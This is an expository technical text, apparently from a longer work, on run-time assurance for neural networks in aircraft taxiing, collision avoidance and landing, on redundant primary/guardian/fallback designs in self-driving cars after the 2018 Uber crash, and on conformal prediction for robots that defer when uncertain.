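When a neural network steers an aircraft, one bad estimate may take it off the runway, so the designer can't accept a known share of wrong answers in return for lower costs, as the operator of a language-model cascade can. Because nobody can yet prove that a large vision network is always right, engineers have looked for designs that keep the aircraft safe whatever the network outputs.

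The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity", as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*. An unverified high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simpler controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe. A monitor selects which controller runs the system. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) point out that only the simple controller and the monitor then need verification.

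The hard part is deciding when to switch. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still rescue the system, which may be well before anything looks wrong. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) studied a pendulum that a motor balances upright, and calculated a set of states from which the simple controller is certain to bring the pole back. Suppose this controller can recover from any tilt up to 20 degrees, and the pole can tilt another 3 degrees before the motor responds. To guarantee recovery, the monitor has to switch at 17 degrees, even if the network could have saved the pole at 25, so some of the network's skill goes unused.

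Nesti and colleagues also ran the network and the safety functions on one chip but in strictly separate partitions, so the monitor keeps working if the network's software crashes, runs late or is hacked. Without that separation, one software fault could disable both the network and the monitor.

### Run-time assurance

Aviation wants such a design partly because its method for checking software doesn't work for neural networks. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers have to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They write tests for each requirement and then look for code that no test has exercised, since it might do something unintended. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains that a few tests can exercise all of a neural network's code, and that no single weight or line of code corresponds to a requirement.

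The standards body ASTM International published an alternative, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, calls the approach run-time assurance. It applies to any "complex function", meaning a component that has not gone through the accepted assurance process. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches the complex function or the aircraft's behaviour, and a switch can hand control to a recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues say these parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed alone.

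The complex function can be a person instead of software. One of the standard's examples is the ground-collision system on US Air Force F-16s, where the complex function is the pilot. The pilot flies freely until a crash into the ground is imminent. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre and gives control back once the aircraft is clear of terrain.

F3269 uses two limits. Crossing the outer one counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the recovery function takes over. The gap between them has to leave enough time to detect the problem, switch and recover. After a switch, the aircraft may return inside the threshold and the complex function may resume control. The aircraft may also stay between the limits, where it is safe but still under the recovery function's control. If the threshold is too tight, the monitor will intervene when nothing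 is wrong, so ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. Designers should also prevent chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between the two functions.

The standard also limits where the system may operate. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each monitor reliably detects misbehaviour, and R₁, R₂ and so on those in which each recovery function works. The permitted conditions are

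(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

so every situation needs at least one working monitor and one working recovery function. If the monitors work day and night but the only recovery function needs daylight, the aircraft can't use the complex function at night.

### Four monitors for one network

Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet shows why a taxiing aircraft needs a monitor that can slow or stop it. A camera on the right wing looks ahead, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway's centreline and the angle of its heading. An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

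*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports about 4,000 flight-simulator runs of a system in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and a controller steers it. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the runway centreline, had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it, and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The network made errors on clear afternoons because of the aircraft's shadow, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. When Fremont and colleagues reran the failed cases with the aircraft's true position, the controller passed every time, so the network's estimates had caused the failures. Retraining on more varied images raised the pass rate to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, but the network still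 failed at the intersection.

The avionics company Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system around a taxiing network of this kind for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The network uses the camera to steer, while separate monitors estimate the same offset by conventional methods. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) is the main account.

| Monitor | How it estimates the offset | When the system uses it |
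|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up movement from GPS velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When GPS is missing or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up movement from measured acceleration | When the other two are missing |

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. The trust value here is an estimated error in metres, so it is easy to compare across sensors and with the width of the runway.

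The monitors are used together because adding up small movements also adds up small errors. A constant GPS velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the position off by 3 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor adds up twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres in the same minute. The computer-vision monitor measures the offset directly whenever it detects the line, so the system uses its estimate to reset the GPS monitor's position. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from GPS or vision.

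These resets also weaken the monitors' independence. Suppose the vision monitor detects the line of a crossing runway and its position estimate is 4 metres off. The GPS monitor then starts from the wrong position, and so does the inertial monitor if it takes over. All three then agree because they share the same error.

The system also has a confidence monitor for the network, which checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Cofer uses it only to let the system recover from a temporary intervention, not to supply a position. This restriction makes sense because, as with ALVINN's rebuilt images, a familiar image doesn't guarantee a correct output. If the confidence monitor wrongly rates an image as familiar, the aircraft may resume normal taxiing too early, but the position monitors can stop it again.

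### Why slowing down helps

A contingency manager uses the selected estimate to issue one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network responsible for performance, SLOW reduces the speed and HALT stops the aircraft. The manager bases the command on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now, using data on its brakes and the runway.

An aircraft stopped on a runway is in the way of others. Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops as a requirement, alongside staying on the pavement. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

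Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the aircraft taxies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 25 metres. The network has misjudged the heading, so the aircraft drifts 4 centimetres sideways for every metre forward and would drift another metre while stopping. The vision monitor has lost the line, and the GPS monitor's error grows by 0.2 metres per second. Once a second, the manager adds the estimated offset, the drift while stopping and the GPS monitor's error. It commands SLOW if the total exceeds 4 metres and HALT if it exceeds 6.

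| Time | Speed | Offset | Drift while stopping | Monitor error | Total | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | NORMAL |
| 3 s | 10 m/s | 2.20 m | 1.00 m | 1.1 m | 4.3 m | SLOW |
| 6 s | 4 m/s | 3.04 m | 0.16 m | 1.7 m | 4.9 m | SLOW |
| 8 s | 4 m/s | 3.36 m | 0.16 m | 2.1 m | 5.6 m | SLOW |

At full speed the total would have reached 6.1 metres after 6 seconds, and the aircraft would have had to stop. At 4 metres per second the total doesn't pass 6 metres until the check at 10 seconds. If the vision monitor finds the line again at 8 seconds, confirms the offset and cuts the error to 0.3 metres, the total drops to 3.8 metres and the aircraft doesn't need to stop.

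But returning to NORMAL at that moment would trigger another SLOW, because at 10 metres per second the drift while stopping is a metre again, which brings the total to 4.7 metres. To avoid switching back and forth, the manager should calculate the total for the speed it is about to allow, or use a lower limit for speeding up than for slowing down.

SLOW doesn't help with every gap in the data, either, because the GPS monitor's error grows with time. If the line is missing for 60 metres at an intersection, crossing at full speed takes 6 seconds and adds 1.2 metres of error, while crossing at 4 metres per second takes 15 seconds and adds 3 metres. Slowing down is most useful when the missing information will return by itself, as after a brief loss of signal, and less useful when the aircraft has to keep moving to reach it.

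### Bad networks and correct logic

Collins tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. For the network trained on afternoon images, the predicted offset triggered SLOW and HALT.

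This is good evidence that the design can contain the effects of a bad network, and the defect is realistic, given TaxiNet's trouble with shadows. But Cofer reports individual runs rather than failure rates. The defect was also only in the network, so the tests don't show what happens when a monitor gives a wrong output with high confidence.

In addition to testing the selector and the contingency manager, which make the decisions, Collins engineers wrote precise specifications for them. Software then generated both components from the specifications, along with proofs that the components were correct. Another tool, AGREE, checked the design as a set of contracts, each stating what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs hold.

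A contract for the selector might guarantee that it always picks the available monitor with the smallest stated error. Proving this would rule out a programming mistake in the selection, but the stated errors could still be wrong. If the vision monitor is following the wrong line but reports the smallest error, say 0.2 metres, a correct selector will choose it. Ruchkin and colleagues' monitors on the underwater vehicle address this problem by estimating whether a proof's assumptions still hold.

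### Collision avoidance in the air

The next demonstration was a harder task, because an aircraft in flight can't stop. Boeing had trained a neural network to plan a route around another aircraft and back to the original course. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reports that the network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. It took under 60 milliseconds to produce a complete plan for 400 seconds of flight, and Boeing demonstrated it on a full-size Cessna Caravan in 2021. Osipychev and colleagues considered a 2% failure rate too high for the network to work alone.

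In the version Cofer described in 2023, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The run-time assurance system predicts the path of the other aircraft, called the intruder, and its own aircraft's path under each plan. A selector then chooses a plan based on whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart. SOFAI's motion planner used a similar check, but its obstacles were fixed on the map. An intruder can turn, so a plan that passed the check may become dangerous, and the system has to keep checking and replanning.

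The demonstration used a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. It covered encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and a network with a deliberate defect. Cofer gives no success rates for these trials, so they show that the parts can work together but not how often the system would fail.

In most of the simulated failures, the intruder started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable, which suggests a limit to what a monitor can prevent. Suppose the network fails in 200 of 10,000 encounters, the monitor recognises 99% of the bad plans and the backup resolves 95% of the cases it receives. Then about 12 failures would remain. But if 150 of the 200 begin too close for any plan to work, at least 150 would remain, however good the monitor is. Preventing those failures would require detecting the intruder earlier.

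Formal analysis also found a flaw that the 98% figure doesn't reveal. According to Cofer's 2023 slides, a verification tool confirmed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it sometimes failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Designers still need such analysis when they use a monitor, and ASTM tells them not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design.

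### Checking a landing against the runway's shape

The taxiing monitors relied on other sensors. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), at Stanford and an Airbus unit, instead checked a vision network against geometry. They trained the network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image and to predict a standard deviation, the typical size of its error, for each coordinate.

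The system uses the runway's real dimensions to calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners. It then calculates where the corners should appear from that viewpoint and compares them with the network's output. It divides each difference by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A large total means that no viewpoint explains all four corners, so at least one is probably wrong.

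The mathematics gives a threshold for the total. Four corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take up six, which leaves two spare measurements for the check. If the predicted standard deviations are right, the chance that a good image gives a total above x is

e^(−x/2)

A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm per 1,000 good images. If the network's standard deviations are half their correct size, every total is four times its correct value, and about 18% of good images set off the alarm. Overconfidence usually makes a system accept too many errors, but here it makes the system reject too many good outputs. Standard deviations that are too large let more errors through.

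In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and the check detected the error. Valentin and colleagues then introduced an error of that size into all the validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal outputs. This is a strong result for one kind of large error on still images from a dataset, and they say it needs further validation on real-world images.

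The check can't catch errors that together match a different viewpoint. If all four corners shift sideways by the same few pixels, the image may look like the view from an aircraft pointing slightly to one side. Because the check has only two spare measurements, many combinations of errors match some viewpoint almost exactly. Extra runway markings would provide more measurements, but a fault that shifts every point consistently would still pass. A GPS position would help with such a fault because it doesn't come from the image.

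### Switching or blending

Switching suddenly between controllers can itself cause harm. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the example of a pacemaker whose two controllers set rates of 65 and 120 beats per minute. A jump from one rate to the other could make the patient dizzy. Ramakrishna and colleagues instead blend the two outputs in a weighted sum, as a mixture of experts does.

In the ordinary Simplex architecture, the network's weight is always 1 or 0. Ramakrishna and colleagues allowed values in between and used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to choose the weight as a model car drove around an indoor track. The blended system left the track 60% less often than the network alone and drove faster. This comparison shows that adding a second controller helped, but it doesn't show whether blending is better than switching.

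Blending is risky because engineers have verified the simple controller's output, not the mixture. The mixture can cause a collision that the simple controller alone would have avoided, as the averaged steering commands did in the DAMN example with the tree. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore limit the method to systems that can tolerate occasional violations. F3269 requires exactly one source of output at all times, so the recovery function's output cannot be a blend.

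A system can still combine the two methods by blending only within its trigger threshold and switching fully when it crosses that threshold. The taxiing system softens an intervention in another way, using SLOW, which changes the speed in stages but doesn't average the network's steering with anything else.

### When no simple monitor exists

Cofer raises the main objection to the approach, that there may be no monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the safety requirement depends on one distance, several sensors can measure it, and the aircraft can stop.

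One reason to use a network even when other instruments can measure the offset is that a monitor can be much less accurate than the component it checks. In the worked example, an error of 2 metres was tolerable for a monitor with a limit of 6 metres, but too large for holding the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line. This argument fails if the safety limit is as tight as the performance target, as it might be on a narrow taxiway.

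Other tasks have no such measurement. To check whether a network has missed a person in an image, a monitor needs some other way to detect people, which may be as hard to verify as the network. Nesti and colleagues found it difficult to list every unsafe situation even for a small rover, so they used a safety envelope that limits quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. The envelope is simple to check, but it protects only against obstacles that the rover's sensors detect. Self-driving cars that use a guardian to check the main driving system have the same problem.

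*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes a method that replaces the network with a simpler mathematical description and calculates which outputs would keep the whole system safe. The resulting conditions can serve as monitors, so engineers don't have to invent monitors by hand. But a condition on the outputs can't catch every error. For instance, a rule against sudden jumps in the estimated offset would miss an estimate that was steadily wrong by 3 metres.

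The objection therefore limits where run-time assurance is useful more than it refutes the idea. Under F3269's coverage rule, a designer who can't build a monitor for some condition has to keep the complex function from operating in that condition. This may mean handing taxiing over to a pilot at certain intersections, but it may rule out most of the intended use of a network whose main job is to recognise things no other instrument can detect. Cofer expected in 2023 that aviation would begin with small networks that have a few numerical inputs, or with tasks where failure does little harm, and that vision networks would remain difficult wherever the highest assurance was necessary.

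## Primary, guardian and fallback in self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to recognise people in the road, and no simple instrument can do that. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

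The car combined radar, lidar (a laser rangefinder) and a camera in one system (KPBS, 2019). According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, such as between "vehicle" and "other". Each change reset the tracking, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Blind Spot*, so the system couldn't tell that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around her as a stationary object, but then reclassified her as a moving bicycle and dropped the plan.

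By then 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and Volvo's emergency braking was off while the computer drove. The car began to slow gradually and, with about 0.2 seconds left, alerted the person behind the wheel.

At 40 miles per hour, a car travels 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but less than 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, and a hard stop takes about 23 metres. The alert therefore came too late for anyone to use, though an attentive operator might have seen Herzberg without it. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video. Uber had recently cut its test crews to one person per car. The company told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

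### A proposal, a check and an alternative

One remedy is to have several systems monitor the road and vote. If a camera, a radar and a lidar system each decide whether to brake, the car can follow the majority. Braking on a signal from any one of them would miss fewer dangers but triple the unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

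But voting only works if at least two systems give the same answer, and many driving decisions have more than two possible answers. At a motorway exit, one system might place the car's lane on the main road, another on the exit ramp and a third on the hard shoulder. There is no majority, and averaging the three could place the lane on the barrier between the road and the ramp.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, replaces the vote with three roles. Its chief executive and chief technology officer set them out in a 2024 lecture (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*):

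- The primary proposes an answer, such as where the lane runs.
- The guardian judges whether that answer is valid, without proposing one of its own.
- The fallback works out a separate answer, which the car uses if the guardian rejects the primary's.

Mobileye points out that this gives the same result as a majority vote when the decision is yes or no. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, their answer is the majority. If they disagree, the lidar's answer must match one of theirs, so it is the majority answer.

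The roles resemble those in the Simplex architecture, but engineers can't verify a car's fallback as they would a simple controller. Bansal, Yu and colleagues note in *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022) that nobody had built a safety controller that could do everything a self-driving car needs without essentially copying the existing driving software. So Mobileye's fallback is a second driving system, which could also be wrong. The safety argument depends on how rarely two of the three parts are wrong at the same time.

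### The error bound

Suppose each system fails with probability at most e. The primary or fallback fails if its answer is invalid, and the guardian fails if its verdict is wrong. There are four cases:

| Primary's answer | Guardian's verdict | The car follows | The result is bad if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accept (right) | Primary | Never |
| Valid | Reject (wrong) | Fallback | The fallback is also wrong |
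| Invalid | Reject (right) | Fallback | The fallback is also wrong |
| Invalid | Accept (wrong) | Primary | Always |

Every bad result needs at least two failures: guardian and fallback, primary and fallback, or primary and guardian. If the failures are independent, each pair fails together with probability at most e², so

P(the whole fails) ≤ e² + e² + e² = 3e²

If every system fails with probability exactly e, the exact figure is 3e² − 2e³, which is also the error rate of a majority vote among three.

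Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz suggest one failure in 1,000 hours as an example failure rate for each system. With e = 0.001 per hour, the combined system would fail in at most 3 hours out of a million, or about once in 333,000 hours, which is over 300 times less often than any one of the three.

The proof still works if the systems' failures are somewhat dependent. If any two systems fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts, the bound becomes 3ce². With c = 2 that is only 6 in a million, so the failures don't have to be perfectly independent as long as c is small.

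### One shared cause

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that makes several components fail at the same time. Suppose that, on top of the separate failures, one such event disables all three systems in 1 hour out of 10,000. The total is then

3 in a million + 100 in a million = 103 in a million

and the shared cause accounts for 97% of it. Improving each system tenfold would cut the first term from 3 to 0.03 and leave the total at about 100. The engineers would have done a great deal of work for a gain of 3%. Two systems would now fail together about 80 times as often as independence predicts, although the shared event causes only about one in eleven of each system's failures.

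An event that disables any two of the three is enough, since a wrong guardian will reject a good primary in favour of a bad fallback.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults in the sensors that face the road, and two of them could realistically affect the primary, guardian and fallback together. A software fault can freeze or delay images before any of the three systems receives them. A calibration fault gives the car the wrong direction for a sensor, which shifts the objects it detects even though the sensor appears to work normally. If all three systems rely on the same clock or calibration data, they can all be wrong in the same way.

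### Independently built systems that fail together

N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, aims to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program, then running the versions together and taking the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method's main assumption, that the versions fail independently, with 27 versions that programmers wrote independently from one specification.

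Each version then ran on a million automated tests, and according to Ganssle, many of them failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level, though they limited this conclusion to the problem they had set. The experiment undermines the practice of multiplying the versions' failure rates. It doesn't show that voting is useless, because three versions can still beat one when their failures are correlated.

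Independently built systems can still fail together, because some inputs are harder for all of them. Suppose 1% of driving hours are hard, such as fog at night, and each of Mobileye's three systems fails in 10% of those hours and never in the others. Each still has an overall failure rate of 0.001. Even if the failures are independent within the hard hours, the combined system fails in 2.8% of them. That is 280 hours in a million, compared with 3 if failures were independent across all hours. The guardian's average accuracy therefore matters much less than its accuracy in the hours when the primary is wrong.

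N-version programming is getting cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program with language models. If one model writes them all, it may misread the specification the same way each time.

Neural networks can make the same errors even more readily. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to classify images and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors have no linear relationship, and 1 means the two networks are always wrong on the same images.

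| What the two networks had in common | Handwritten letters | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, design and starting method | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Design and starting method | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Training the networks on different images helped somewhat, but giving them different designs made almost no difference. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising a pair of networks for making the same mistakes. A very strong penalty brought the correlation between their mistakes below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from 91% to about 72%.

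They give a formula for what a correlation of ρ does to two systems that each fail with probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If each network fails with probability p = 0.001 and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail in 1 case out of a million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to 11 cases. At a correlation of 0.58, both fail in about 580 cases out of a million, so the second network catches less than half of the first one's failures.

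The networks were wrong about 9% to 34% of the time on these toy images, so the same correlations may not hold for a car's rare failures. The formula still shows how demanding the independence assumption is, because the p² term matters only when ρ is about as small as p or smaller.

### Separate sensors

Mobileye divides perception into a camera-only subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem. It argues that the chance of the whole system missing a critical object is then the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it. Within each subsystem, Mobileye also uses different algorithms for the same job. For example, one algorithm detects vehicles by their appearance in a single camera, and another by triangulating between several cameras.

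Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, which the company built to show that each channel is complete. In an ordinary fused system such as Uber's, the sensors complement each other but none can take over. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same distinction, arguing that a system designed to need all three sensors probably can't build an accurate picture of its surroundings when one stops working.

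Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue for training the systems separately. In their mathematical example, radar and lidar are each wrong with probability e. The camera is equally reliable, but its answer is a combination of three inputs that takes a long time to learn. A single network trained on everything quickly learns to use radar and lidar. The camera then helps only when those two disagree, which happens in about 1 in 500 examples if e = 0.001. The network's error stays near e for about 1/e times as long as the camera system would take to learn alone. Three separately trained systems combined by a vote reach an error of order e² much sooner.

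This is a good reason not to rely on one large network. But the example assumes that the three sensors' errors are independent, so it isn't evidence that they are.

The physical argument is stronger because at least some causes of failure affect only one channel. Direct sunlight, for example, can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance. Gottschalk and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation between errors fell to about 0.24. At least three of the five networks were right on 82% of the digits, compared with the 90% expected if their errors were independent.

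Different viewing angles separate two systems much less than different sensors do, so the correlation between failures in a car could be lower than 0.24. At 0.24, two systems that each fail with probability 0.001 would fail together 241 times in a million.

Channels with separate sensors can still share other sources of error. A wrong map would mislead both channels if both used it. Mobileye labels training data automatically and trains small networks to imitate a large "teacher" network, and a mistake in the labels or the teacher could spread to every system that learns from it. Also, with two sensor channels and three roles, two of the roles have to share a channel. Assigning camera, radar and lidar to one role each, as in the braking example, avoids this only if radar and lidar are also separate from each other.

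A guardian can also differ from the primary in what it has to decide. Bansal and colleagues point out that a car must detect obstacles but need not classify them, and that when one network learns both tasks, an error in one can lead to an error in the other. Their design adds a simple lidar algorithm that detects obstacles without classifying them and overrides the driving software when that software misses one. In simulation, the car behaved safely within the algorithm's known limits. A check like this would not have depended on whether Herzberg was classified as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", though it might still miss obstacles that the lidar can't detect.

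### The cost of proving independence

Mobileye says separate channels also make testing practical. It estimates that testing a fused system after each software update takes hundreds of millions of hours of data, while testing separate channels takes only tens of thousands.

The arithmetic is right if the channels are independent. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers must run it for about 300 million hours without a failure. Two independent channels would reach the same target if each failed less than once in 10,000 hours. Showing that takes about 30,000 hours without a failure per channel, or slightly more if the 95% confidence must cover both channels together.

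But the engineers also have to show that the failures are independent, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that doing so cancels the saving. In the example, the correlation has to be below about 0.0001. The uncertainty in a measured correlation is roughly 2/√N after N hours, so reducing that uncertainty to 0.0001 takes about 400 million hours.

This is the most serious objection to the design's safety case. Mobileye can reply that engineers have physical reasons to expect a low correlation. That reply is reasonable for sunlight and radar, but much weaker for causes nobody has thought of, which are the ones a long test is meant to find.

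### Four architectures compared

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without supervision. They built a probability model of each design and calculated how the design would change as parts failed over 35,000 hours.

Each complex part, such as a planner or a checker, failed once in 100,000 hours on average. In the baseline, 12.5% of those failures came from causes shared between parts. A failed part gave wrong outputs 30% of the time and no output otherwise. If the car had no usable plan, it carried out an emergency stop prepared in advance, which succeeded 85% of the time.

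| Design | How it chooses a plan | Safety | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | Main and backup planners each have their own checker | Highest, but declines with time | Fairly long |
| Channel-wise | One checker judges both planners | Second overall, and steady | Short |
| AD-EYE | A checker limits the main planner, but nothing checks the backup | Lower | Between the two above |
| Three-way vote | Takes the answer that two channels roughly share | Depends on how often healthy channels disagree | Longest if they seldom disagree, shortest if they often do |

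The channel-wise design is closest to Mobileye's. It differs mainly in that its checker also judges the fallback's plan and its fallback only stops the car. If both planners are wrong and the checker works, the car makes an emergency stop, whereas under Mobileye's basic rule it would follow the fallback's bad plan.

The results for voting partly support Mobileye's case against it. When healthy channels disagreed once in 10,000 hours, voting was the least safe design and kept the car running for the shortest time, because each disagreement triggered an emergency stop that could fail. When they disagreed only once in a million hours, voting kept the car running longest. Channels that each plan a whole route might well disagree more often than once in 10,000 hours.

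Changing the share of common-cause failures affected how long the cars lasted but hardly affected how many ended up safe. This differs from the calculation above, where the shared cause dominated, because the two calculations measure different things. Drago and colleagues ran each car without repairs until it stopped for good or failed dangerously, so every car eventually had some failure. The channel-wise design is meant to stop the car after the first failure, so its final result depends heavily on whether the emergency stop works. The 3e² bound includes no emergency stop and counts only simultaneous failures.

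The model also treats failures as permanent, which suits a broken computer better than a network that misses a pedestrian for two seconds and then detects the next one. Drago and colleagues had no measured failure rates for the parts, so they gave the same rate to every complex part in all four designs, and they present the results as comparisons rather than predictions. The ranking is useful evidence about how the designs handle broken parts, but it provides little evidence of how often a guardian would accept a bad plan from a working primary.

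### Evidence from the road

That last number would have to come from driving data. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024) requires the company's cars to fail no more often than human drivers and to avoid unreasonable risks, with the boundary of unreasonable risk stated openly. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* describes the technical paper behind these requirements.

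Mobileye has also published the theorem, described the division into sensor channels and disclosed that the two development cars exist. It says it tests its detection software on recordings from billions of miles of customers' driving. These accounts contain no measured failure rates for a primary, guardian or fallback on the road, and no count of how often two of them failed together, so we can't tell from them whether the real figure is closer to 3 or 300 in a million.

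A fairly modest release of data would help show whether the systems fail independently. Suppose Mobileye ran all three on a million hours of recordings from cars that carry every sensor, and each failed in about 1,000 of those hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together in about one hour. A common cause that made both fail in 1 of every 10,000 hours would produce about 100 such hours, which would be easy to detect. A million hours would still be far too few to prove the correlation low enough for a target of one failure in 100 million hours.

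## Robots that ask for help when several answers remain

Conformal prediction gives a robot a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a trust value. If only one answer remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks for help. A household robot can often tolerate one mistake in twenty, and 99 labelled examples can be enough to set the method's threshold for that error rate, provided new cases resemble them. By contrast, proving that a car fails less than once in 100 million hours takes an enormous amount of driving.

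### From scores to a set of labels

An engineer first chooses a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the stranger an example looks with a given label. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that a classifier assigns to the label. The engineer then calculates the score of each example in a calibration set, using the example's true label. The calibration set consists of labeled examples that were not used in training.

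For a new input, the system tries every possible label y, calculates its score s(y) and compares it with the n calibration scores. The label's p-value is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(y)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few calibration examples looked as strange with their true labels as the new input does with label y. The system keeps every label whose p-value is above ε, the error rate the engineer will accept.

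Suppose a classifier reports whether a thruster on an underwater vehicle is healthy or faulty. The engineer has 99 calibration cases and sets ε to 0.05. The system keeps a label if at least five calibration scores are as high as the label's own score, which means the label's score is no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score. If that calibration score is 0.70, the system keeps any label that scores 0.70 or lower.

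| Input | Label | Probability | Score | Calibration scores as high | p-value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Healthy | 0.92 | 0.08 | 59 | 0.60 | Yes |
| First | Faulty | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.02 | No |
| Second | Healthy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 19 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Second | Faulty | 0.40 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.09 | Yes |

The system treats the thruster as healthy on the first input and defers on the second. It should also defer when the set is empty. For example, if the 95th score were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60 to enter the set, so an input with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would produce an empty set.

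The guarantee follows from a ranking argument, which Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) prove in *ENCP*. The new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score with its true label is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and if it is, the true label survives. The classifier's probabilities don't need to be accurate, but a poor classifier raises the threshold, so more labels survive and the system defers more often.

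### What the guarantee leaves out

The 95% is an average over all the cases and calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. Statisticians call it coverage, which is different from the share of cases in which the system acts. It may not hold for each kind of case. If 10% of inputs come from murky water, the prediction sets could contain the truth for every clear input and only half of the murky ones, and the average would still be 95%.

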